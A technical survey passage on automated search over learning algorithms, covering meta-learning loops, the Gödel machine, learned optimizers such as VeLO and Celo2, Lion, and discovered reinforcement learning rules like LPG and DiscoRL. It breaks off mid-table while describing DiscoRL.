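# Automated search over learning algorithms and agent designs as a route to self-improvement

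## What is being searched for when the search is over learners?

In machine learning, an engineer normally picks an optimizer, a loss function and a network design, and a computer then adjusts the network's weights until it performs some task well. Since the 1980s, a branch of the field called meta-learning, or learning to learn, has tried to automate the engineer's part too, using a program that searches through possible learning procedures and keeps the ones that learn best. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to AI agents by searching over the code around a language model. These searches produce learners, meaning anything that turns data, experience or a task description into competent behaviour. An optimizer is a learner in this sense, and so is an agent's code together with the model it runs on. AI research itself uses learners to make progress, so a search that produces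 better ones might speed up later searches, which is why the subject belongs to the study of self-improving AI.

### Two loops

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, searches for a good policy. In a video game, a policy is a function that picks an action for each state of the game. As the program plays and collects reward, an update rule (the procedure that determines how parameters change after new experience) shifts the policy towards actions that led to reward. The resulting policy can usually play only that game.

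When the search varies the update rule, a program proposes a rule, uses it to train a new policy in each of fifty games, and records how well the fifty policies play. It then adjusts the rule and repeats the process. Each run of the rule on one game is the inner loop, and the search that changes the rule is the outer loop. The search produces an update rule that cannot play a game itself, but a researcher can use it to train a policy on a fifty-first game.

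The outer loop is itself a program that proposes update rules and decides which to keep. A further search could try different versions of that program and keep whichever finds the best update rules for a given amount of computing. Alternatively, the levels could merge, so that the program that proposes changes can also change itself.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the middle case in the same terms. The outer loop samples a task, runs the inner loop on it, and adjusts the learning algorithm so that it produces better policies. Which parameters each loop updates is a design decision. Often some of a policy's parameters change within each task while others change only in the outer loop.

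### The general problem

In symbols, a search over learners tries to find

$$L^{*} = \underset{L \in \mathcal{L}}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p}\big[\,S_T(L(T))\,\big]$$

$L$ is one candidate learner, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the search space, the set of learners the outer loop can reach. $T$ is a task drawn from the probability distribution $p$. $L(T)$ is what the learner produces by running on $T$ (a trained policy in the example), and $S_T$ measures how well that product performs on $T$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, and $\arg\max$ picks the learner with the highest average, $L^{*}$. A real search uses only a finite number of tasks, $N$, so it maximizes the plain mean $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_{T_i}(L(T_i))$, which is called the outer score.

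A learning rule can have the highest mean score and still fail completely on some tasks. If one rule trains policies that score 90, 90 and 0 on three games, and another trains policies that score 55 on each, the first wins with a mean of 60.

The formula also doesn't specify when to measure the learner's performance. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) writes the learner as a function $f_\theta$ that takes the states, actions and rewards seen so far in one task and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy. The outer loop chooses $\theta$ to maximize the sum of rewards over the whole learning run. This objective ranks a rule that learns quickly above a slower one that reaches the same final level, whereas a score taken only at the end would rank them equal.

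A learner that memorizes its training examples would score well if the outer loop tested it on those same examples. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) therefore splits each task's data into training and validation sets. The inner loop minimizes training error, and the outer loop sums validation error across tasks. Each task has its own weights $w^j$, but all tasks share the parameters $\lambda$, which represent the learner.

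This split does not address the problem of a learner that suits only the tasks used in the search. To detect that, a researcher needs held-out tasks, which the search did not use. A new task from the same distribution is a fairly mild test. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) studies a harder one: tasks with zero probability in the search distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(M)=0$, and positive probability in the test distribution, $p_{\text{test}}(M)>0$. For example, after a search on fifty maze games, another maze would be a mild test, while a racing game would be a hard one. Meta-generalization is how well a learner performs outside the set of tasks that produced it, and a claim of good meta-generalization means little unless one knows which of these tests it is based on.

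### Five choices

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) sorts the field along three axes, which are what the search varies, how it searches, and why, with the last covering both the objective and the tasks. Separating the objective from the tasks and adding the amount of computation used gives five choices that define any search over learners.

| Choice | Search for an update rule | Search for a better searcher |
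|---|---|---|
| Search space | Formulas or networks that update a policy | Procedures that look for update rules |
| Outer score | Average reward of the policies after training | Quality of the best rule a procedure finds within a fixed budget |
| Task set | Fifty games | Several separate rule-finding problems |
| Search method | Gradients, evolution or a language model's proposals | The same methods, or the searcher acting on itself |
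| Compute budget | Candidates × games × cost of one training run | A complete search for an update rule, for every searcher and every problem |

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes two families of search over learners. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the outer loop searches only for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn any task in the distribution. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which stays fixed. The other family trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Its weights change only in the outer loop, so within a task it has to learn through changes in its internal activity. Both families can in theory represent any learning algorithm, but a search may still never get close to the good ones.

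The outer score has to distinguish between bad candidates, because at the start all of them are bad. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria, and gets no signal because every candidate fails. He thinks deceptive scores, which reward steps that lead to a dead end, are worse, and he expects most scores that people can write down for very ambitious goals to be deceptive.

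When researchers search for learning algorithms automatically, they must design the environments used to evaluate the algorithms instead of the algorithms themselves. Clune asks how narrow this set of environments should be and whether it should widen during the search. A varied set penalizes tricks that work in only one game, which is one reason the resulting algorithms can work across a range of tasks.

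The search method depends partly on the space being searched. One method follows a meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the outer score with respect to the learner's own parameters, computed through the learning process. The meta-gradient gives a precise direction for the next change, but computing it requires differentiating through a long chain of learning steps, and memory runs short. Evolutionary search needs only the score. It varies candidates, scores them and builds new ones from the better or more promising ones. A third method has a language model read a candidate's code and write a changed version. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, argue that this removed a bottleneck, because earlier systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights, where viable changes are rare, and a language model greatly narrows the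 search.

The computing budget limits every other choice in the search. Testing a thousand candidate rules on fifty games, at one hour per training run, takes 50,000 hours of computing. Clune notes the usual ways to reduce this, which are simpler tasks, shorter tasks and fewer outer-loop steps, but each makes the search less like the setting in which people would want to use the learner.

### Three grades of self-improvement

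People use the word "self-improvement" for results of very different strength. It helps to grade them by which part of the system gets better.

- **Grade one:** a search finds a better learner once. Researchers take the new update rule away and use it, and the search that found it works exactly as it did before.
- **Grade two:** the better learner goes to work in the next round. The new rule might train the networks on which the following round of search relies, so that gains build on one another, while the procedure for proposing and choosing candidates stays as people wrote it.
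- **Grade three:** the searching procedure itself improves, so that the same effort buys larger gains than it used to. This is recursive improvement in the strict sense.

A score that rises round after round is weak evidence for grade three, because a fixed search can also keep finding improvements for a long time. The direct check is to give the old and new searchers the same starting point and budget, and compare what they find.

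Ren and colleagues define self-improvement differently, as a lasting update to an agent's model, or to the code and prompts around it, driven by signals from the agent's own activity. An agent that writes a useful routine and stores it for later meets that definition, even if it is no better at writing the next routine. The definition specifies where a change comes from but not whether one improvement helps produce the next, which the grades are meant to capture.

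### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The idea of grade three is older than any attempt to build it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often cited as 1966), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine could design still better ones. The inference is hard to fault, but it starts from a machine that is already superhuman, and, as Ren and colleagues observe, Good gave no algorithm.

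Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb, a kind of algorithm, as pieces of code that it could alter and test. Much of its success depended on the user, who in effect supplied the outer score by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), aimed for a system that could improve how it learns without a person's help. He wrote that a system that learns how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. It should then go on to further meta-levels, improving how it improves those strategies. One part of the thesis applied genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, to itself and added further levels above that. He reported that his experiments showed no concrete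 case of self-reference, and he judged the computers of the day far too small to make one likely.

From 1994, Schmidhuber worked on programs that could modify the way they modified themselves. A routine he named the success-story algorithm checked from time to time whether reward had been coming in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this test. The test could not guarantee that the surviving changes were the best available. Schmidhuber (2020) recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that this limitation led him to the Gödel machine.

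Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the test with a proof. The machine's initial software has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all future rewards:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

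In this expression, $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the current time, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is the possibly unknown distribution that governs how the environment responds. While the problem solver runs, the proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the software and a proof that running this program now yields higher utility than leaving the software alone. When it finds both, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

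Most of the theory depends on the comparison with "leaving the software alone". A machine that leaves its software alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any such alternative. Schmidhuber calls each accepted change globally optimal in this sense, relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and assuming the axioms are consistent. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the present one makes possible, so there is no separate meta-level to consider. The machine can even adopt a new utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one.

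### Why practical systems test instead

The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof in a consistent formal system of this kind, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits and "cannot do much either" where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But engineers often adopt unproven changes after trying them out. The machine can handle uncertainty about the world, since its axioms can include probabilities and the proof need only concern expected reward. The difficulty is deriving anything useful about a large neural network from axioms. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a subroutine that runs twice as fast, and few interesting changes to a learner are that easy to prove useful.

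In 2019, Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would not rely on proof. They would start from very little and learn network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. His precedent was Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind without verifying anything in advance. He conceded that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and the open question was how to succeed with far less.

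Clune was also a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent keeps Schmidhuber's aim but drops his proof requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hold that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. The researchers therefore test the changed agent on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

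Testing requires a repeatable task. Schmidhuber's machine runs for only one lifetime, and fully testing a single lifelong strategy would take all of it, which is part of why he wanted proofs. Researchers can reset a benchmark and run it again, so systems that rely on testing tend to use tasks that can be reset and scored quickly.

A test is also noisy. If an agent solves half of all tasks and a rewrite raises its true rate to 53%, the rewritten version will still score lower roughly one time in three when each version attempts its own random sample of 100 tasks. A test measures how a change performs now, whereas the Gödel machine's proof also covers the later changes that the first change makes possible. A search that keeps only immediate winners can therefore get stuck, which is one reason to store weaker candidates too.

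Learners can be tested without a separate outer optimizer. In *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) let a neural network modify itself and gave more computing time to the versions that performed better. They report that the network also improved its self-modifications on classic control tasks and on bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The tasks were small, and people had still written the rule for allocating computing time.

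## Can an optimizer be learned, and does it work on tasks it was not trained on?

An optimizer turns a gradient into a change in a network's weights. It makes a good first case for a search over learners, because almost every neural network needs one and people have so far mostly written the rule by hand. The simplest rule is gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Adam, the rule behind much large-scale training, also keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it reads:

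$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first average smooths out noise between one batch of data and the next. Dividing by the square root of the second gives each weight its own step size, so a weight whose gradients are always tiny still moves. A common variant, AdamW, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero (weight decay). People found these formulas through analysis and trial and error, so better ones may well exist.

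### Replacing the rule with a network

A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a function $U$ that has adjustable parameters $\theta$ of its own:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, s_t;\, \theta)$$

The term $s_t$ holds running averages and anything else the optimizer stores. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *VeLO* that gradient descent is the special case in which $U$ multiplies the gradient by $\alpha$, so $\theta$ is a single number. If $U$ is a neural network, $\theta$ contains all of its weights and the rule can take many more forms.

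*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard small learned optimizer, a network applied to one weight at a time. The network takes features such as the weight's gradient and running averages and outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the weight moves by $0.001\,d\,e^{0.001m}$. Since the same network handles every weight, an optimizer developed on a model with a few thousand weights can also run on one with a billion.

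To score a given $\theta$, the outer loop, called meta-training, uses it to train a network for $N$ steps and records the loss, either at the end or averaged over the run. The choice of loss affects how well the learned optimizer generalizes. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer scored on training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data, while one scored on validation loss reached lower test loss than existing methods on new tasks.

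### Estimating a gradient through thousands of steps

With $F(\theta)$ as the loss after $N$ steps, the obvious way to improve $\theta$ is to follow the meta-gradient. Every weight update depends on $\theta$ and on the weights left by the previous update, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_N}{\partial w_N} \left( \prod_{i=k+1}^{N} \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial w_{i-1}} \right) \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial \theta}$$

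where $\ell_N$ is the final loss. The product in the middle causes the trouble. If each step stretches a small disturbance by 1%, then 10,000 steps multiply it by about $10^{43}$, and if each step shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing is left. Cutting the run into short pieces saves memory, but it biases the gradient, because the calculation ignores any effect that a change has after its piece ends.

Evolution strategies avoid differentiation altogether. The method draws a random change $\varepsilon$ to the optimizer's parameters, with variance $\sigma^2$, and carries out two training runs, one with $\theta+\varepsilon$ and one with $\theta-\varepsilon$. If the first run ends with the lower loss, $\varepsilon$ was probably a good direction. Averaging over $P$ such pairs gives an estimate of the gradient:

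$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \varepsilon_i \left[ F(\theta+\varepsilon_i) - F(\theta-\varepsilon_i) \right]$$

Evolution strategies need not keep a population of competing candidates from one round to the next. The estimate is unbiased for a smoothed version of $F$, its average over small random changes to $\theta$. Metz, Harrison and colleagues consider the smoothing an advantage, since a tiny change in $\theta$ can lead to a quite different training run. The drawback is that each pair requires two complete runs. A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, updates $\theta$ after short segments, typically of 50 steps. It multiplies each new loss difference by the sum of all the random changes so far, so the estimate includes the later effects of early changes and stays unbiased.

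### VeLO

VeLO was Google's attempt to make one optimizer for all of deep learning. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network with 512 hidden units takes in summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the weights of a much smaller network with four units per layer. The smaller network computes the update for each weight, so the larger one runs once per matrix instead of once per weight.

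The training tasks came from a generator that drew a model type, a dataset, a loss function and a network shape at random. It also varied the tasks, for example by changing numerical precision or rescaling weights. Since running times differed by a factor of more than a thousand, the generator favoured quick tasks. A curriculum moved from short runs and small models to longer runs and larger models. The optimizer was scored on the final training loss, and evolution strategies estimated the gradient of that score from full-length runs. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's specialized AI chips).

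Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks, each of which could be trained on one chip in under an hour. They measured its speed by how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks, more than four times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. On more than 85% of tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently configured runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam. VeLO also learned its own step-size schedule, which warms up at the start and decays at the end.

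These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, so they were a mild test. In harder tests, VeLO's performance relative to tuned baselines dropped for models above roughly 500 million parameters and for runs approaching 200,000 steps. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. When VeLO was used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, the robot learned a slower gait than it did with Adam under one training method and never got past standing still under another.

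### The 2023 re-evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks: image classification (ImageNet), medical image reconstruction (FastMRI), prediction of advertising clicks (Criteo) and prediction of molecular properties (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, without tuning them for each workload.

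VeLO requires the user to set the number of training steps in advance, despite the claim that it has no hyperparameters, meaning settings that a user must choose. Rezk and colleagues tested it with the number of steps that fitted the time limit and with 75% of that number. VeLO reached the training target in time only with the shorter setting on Criteo (after 6,088 seconds) and only with the longer one on OGBG (after 13,215 seconds). The learning-rate schedule that their re-evaluation used for Adam also needs a planned length, so VeLO is no worse than ordinary practice in this respect.

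The second claim was that VeLO reaches lower losses. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on only one workload, OGBG, where its loss was 0.0153 and Adam's was 0.0165. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. Its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimizers on ImageNet but the highest on OGBG.

To compare speed, the researchers set a target for each workload and timed how long each optimizer took to reach it. They combined the results into a score for each optimizer, where 1 means it was fastest on every workload and 0 means it received no credit on any.

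| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Heavy ball and Nesterov momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

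Adam clearly beats VeLO on training loss, which VeLO's meta-training was meant to reduce. Yet VeLO has the best validation scores by time, a result the paper's summary omits. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several workloads overfit when trained too far, so an optimizer that is worse at reducing training loss can score better on new data. That may be right, but they did not test it separately.

Rezk and colleagues tested only four workloads and did not rerun the 83 small tasks, so VeLO's large speed-ups there may still hold. But their results weaken the case that VeLO was worth its training compute. An optimizer that took 4,000 TPU-months to train has to save time on many later tasks, and the four workloads were ordinary ones that partly overlapped with VeLO's training tasks.

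### Learning less and transferring further

More recent work needs far less compute because the network learns less. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) used 4.5 GPU-hours for meta-training on four image classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. Their network learns only the direction of the update. A fixed formula rescales it to a standard size, and the user picks the learning rate, as with Adam. They argue that an earlier version failed on large tasks because it also learned the learning-rate schedule. The rescaling lowered the loss of a small language model from 3.96 to 3.81. Randomly rescaling the weights of the training tasks made a bigger difference, since the loss was 4.42 without it.

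Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 outperformed tuned AdamW. This is a hard test of meta-generalization, because the search that produced the rule used tiny images and the rule was applied to text. On an image task with 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than its longest meta-training run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It uses more memory than Adam, and the full version takes about 1.3 times as long to run.

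But Celo2 also relies on a step that people designed. Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, takes Adam-style momentum and orthogonalizes it, which means adjusting the update for each weight matrix so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. Celo2 does the same to its network's output. In one comparison, on a language model with 124 million parameters, the two optimizers differed only in whether this step received momentum or the learned update. Muon finished with a loss of 3.35636 and Celo2 with 3.35588, so replacing momentum with the learned update helped very little.

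Huang and colleagues traced another weakness, a tendency to fail late in long runs, to meta-training that always restarts from a fresh network. The optimizer is therefore rarely trained on the late stages. Their method saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and often restarts from there. On its own, this makes meta-training unstable, so the optimizer first imitates AdamW or Muon and gradually switches to reducing the loss directly. With less than seven hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, the method raised the ImageNet accuracy of a basic learned optimizer from 32% to 75% on one type of network. The version built on Celo2 beat AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but not on one with 1.3 billion.

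Huang and colleagues concede that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They attribute this to the small scale of meta-training, which they lacked the resources to increase. Eugene Belilovsky is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Neither result has had an outside test like VeLO's.

Reinforcement learning remains difficult for learned optimizers for related reasons. In *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that an agent's gradients are noisy and change in character during training. A poor optimizer also produces a poor policy, which collects poor data for the next update. They trained several agents at once, each at a different stage, so that the optimizer was trained on early and late gradients together. After training on toy tasks, it also worked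 on simulated robots. Celo2 matched a tuned AdamW on Atari games, although its meta-training included no reinforcement learning.

### Rules written as code

A search can also look for a formula that people can read. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, varied short programs, scored them on small tasks and simplified the promising ones. The result was Lion:

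$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so apart from weight decay ($\lambda w_t$), every weight moves by the same amount, $\eta$. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. In language modelling, Chen and colleagues report results similar to or better than Adam's, with larger gains for larger batches. They also name cases where the improvement was small or not statistically significant. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads.

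A readable rule is easy to analyse, copy and repair. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes RLion, a later version of Lion that replaces the abrupt sign function with a smooth arctangent because Lion sometimes failed to converge. Nobody could make such a repair to VeLO by reading its weights. But a short formula can do less. VeLO varies its step sizes by up to a factor of a million between parts of a network and changes them during training, whereas Lion's users have to set the schedule themselves.

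The search also takes a lot of compute. According to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a single run of Lion's search evaluated 30,000 functions, even though it started from hand-designed optimizers. The search can't use gradients to improve a program's structure, and programs with different structures are hard to run in parallel on one chip.

Small-scale tests can influence which rule a search finds. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used training runs of only 500 steps and found another sign-based rule that includes parts of Adam. The rule's running averages discount old gradients faster than Adam's do, which may help in short runs and hurt in long ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, treats transfer from small tests to full-scale training as an open question for every discovered rule.

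Language models can now write the candidate programs. In *CliffSearch* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Claude started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and produced three further generations of eight candidates each. The search stayed close to human designs, with variants of Muon among the leading candidates in two of the four runs. A reviewing agent marked down one candidate for originality because the candidate mainly fixed a bug in its parent. All candidates had to use the same hyperparameters, which simplifies the comparison but can favour a rule that suits those settings. The results therefore don't show how the winner would perform against a well-tuned Muon.

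### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer's parameters must themselves be trained, usually with Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported that an already trained learned optimizer could instead be used to train new ones from scratch. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used no hand-designed optimizers at all.

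In one experiment, ten learned optimizers that started with random parameters trained one another. About every three hours, a program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time it then assigned a different trainer from the group. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged. After some days they caught up with Adam at a single fixed learning rate, and then improved faster. By the end they outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned separately for each task. These tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result gives no evidence that the optimizers work on other kinds of tasks.

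On the scale of self-improvement, the experiment clearly reaches grade two, because it used better optimizers to train the next ones. It also contains an element of grade three, because the optimizer that turns meta-gradients into new parameters is part of the search, and it was improving. The rest of the search stayed as people had designed it, including the network architecture, the tasks, the method of estimating gradients and the rules for comparing and replacing optimizers. The evidence for faster improvement is also indirect, since the paper reports no comparison of an early and a late trainer with the same starting point and budget.

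The VeLO team, which included several of the same researchers, later tried using VeLO to train learned optimizers. In three tests with evolution strategies, it matched or beat Adam in two and diverged in the third. The team wrote that the earlier self-trained optimizers were not reliable enough to take over meta-training, and judged self-improving optimizers "currently out of reach". Training an optimizer was too different from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

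Newer attempts store improvements as text and code. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes language-model agents that adjust the optimizer while a network trains. They carry what they learn into the next run as a prompt, a playbook of procedures and lessons, a library of code, and a rule for how often to step in. Other agents revise this material between runs. This fits grade two because the language model's weights, the revising agents' instructions and the evaluator stay fixed. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the revising agent can also edit its own prompt. However, that system designs optimizers for problems without gradients, so its results are not direct evidence about training neural networks.

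## How do machines discover reinforcement learning rules?

An optimizer starts from the gradient of a loss that somebody has already chosen. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is much of the problem, because the environment supplies rewards but no list of correct actions. A reinforcement learning rule fills this gap by setting targets. From a stretch of recent experience, it works out what the policy should have done and what the agent's predictions should have been, and the agent's weights then move towards those targets. The usual prediction is a value, meaning the total future reward that the agent expects from a state. Temporal-difference learning, for instance, sets this target:

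$$\hat{v}(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received and $v(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Bootstrapping means building one prediction's target from another prediction. The policy's target favours actions that turned out better than the value estimate.

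Three hand-designed rules, A2C, PPO and DQN, are the baselines in most of the experiments below. A2C and PPO train a policy using a value estimate, and PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. DQN learns a value for every action and takes the one with the highest value.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Early searches kept the value function and looked only for a better way to update the policy. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) used an evolution strategy, and the rule it found transferred to simulated robots similar to those in the search. MetaGenRL (2020) used a meta-gradient, and its rule also transferred to unfamiliar robots. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) searched for the whole rule, including what the agent should predict, and called the result Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

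An LPG agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. The rule is a recurrent network with weights $\eta$. It processes 20 steps of experience in reverse order, so later rewards can influence the targets for earlier steps. At each step it receives the reward, a marker for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the action taken, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ move in this direction:

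$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)\right]$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term pulls $y$ towards $\hat y$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the pull. The network never receives the observation or the list of possible actions, so the same $\eta$ can train an agent in a game with a different screen and different controls.

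The outer loop searches for the $\eta$ that gives the highest expected reward at the end of an agent's training, averaged over environments and starting weights. It follows a meta-gradient, which the researchers computed over short windows of updates because whole lifetimes did not fit in memory. The search is difficult because $y$ has no effect on behaviour at first, so the outer loop has to find a useful meaning for $y$ and a way of using it at the same time. The researchers added penalties on extreme targets and used a separate procedure to choose the learning rate for each environment. Meta-training tended to become very unstable when they removed any of these measures.

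The 15 training environments were toy problems, all variations on small grid worlds or on chains of choices whose reward arrives only at the end. LPG outperformed A2C on most of them. Oh and colleagues also ran the search with an ordinary value function in place of $y$. This made meta-training more stable but produced a much worse rule, so most of the benefit came from letting the search decide what to predict.

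The predictions resembled values. When the researchers trained a small network to recover true values from $y$ on new grid worlds, it did almost as well as one given values from temporal-difference learning. It also recovered values for shorter time horizons, which could not be recovered from a single value estimate. The method does not guarantee that $y$ converges during training, but in their tests two different random starting points led to nearly the same predictions.

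An LPG trained only on toy environments produced agents that, surprisingly, outscored humans on 14 of the 57 video games in the standard Atari collection. It learned slowly on *Breakout* and got stuck early on *Yars' Revenge*, and A2C remained stronger overall. The number of games above human level rose quickly as the researchers added toy environments to the training, and the delayed-reward chains helped most. This suggests that the choice of training tasks limited the rule at least as much as the search method did.

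### Rules as readable formulas

LPG is a network, so it can't be read as an equation. Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) searched for formulas instead, evolving loss functions as structured symbolic expressions. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) notes that such a search can only find rules that its symbols can express.

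Discovered Policy Optimisation (2022) combined the two approaches. It searched within mirror learning, a family of policy updates that includes PPO and whose members all have theoretical guarantees. Each member is partly defined by a drift function, which penalizes the new policy for moving away from the old one. The researchers first trained a neural network to serve as the drift function, then studied what it had learned and wrote a short formula with the same main features. Both versions achieved state-of-the-art results on simulated robots in the Brax physics simulator and transferred to settings not used in the search.

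Searches with little built-in structure had not yet beaten the best hand-designed rules. Mirror learning made the search easier by excluding most bad rules in advance, but it also excluded any rule with a different kind of prediction, the part of LPG that had mattered most.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind returned to the LPG approach on a far larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which *Nature* published. DiscoRL, their name for the discovered rule, is again a network, which they call the meta-network. It trains agents that have five kinds of output:

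| Output | What it is | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | The policy | Meta-network |
| $y(s)$ | A prediction for each state, with no preset meaning | Meta-network |
| $z(s,a)$ | A prediction for each state and action, with no preset meaning | Meta-network |
| $q(s,a)$ | The value of an action | Hand-designed |
| $p(s,a)$ | An auxiliary prediction about the policy | Hand-designed |

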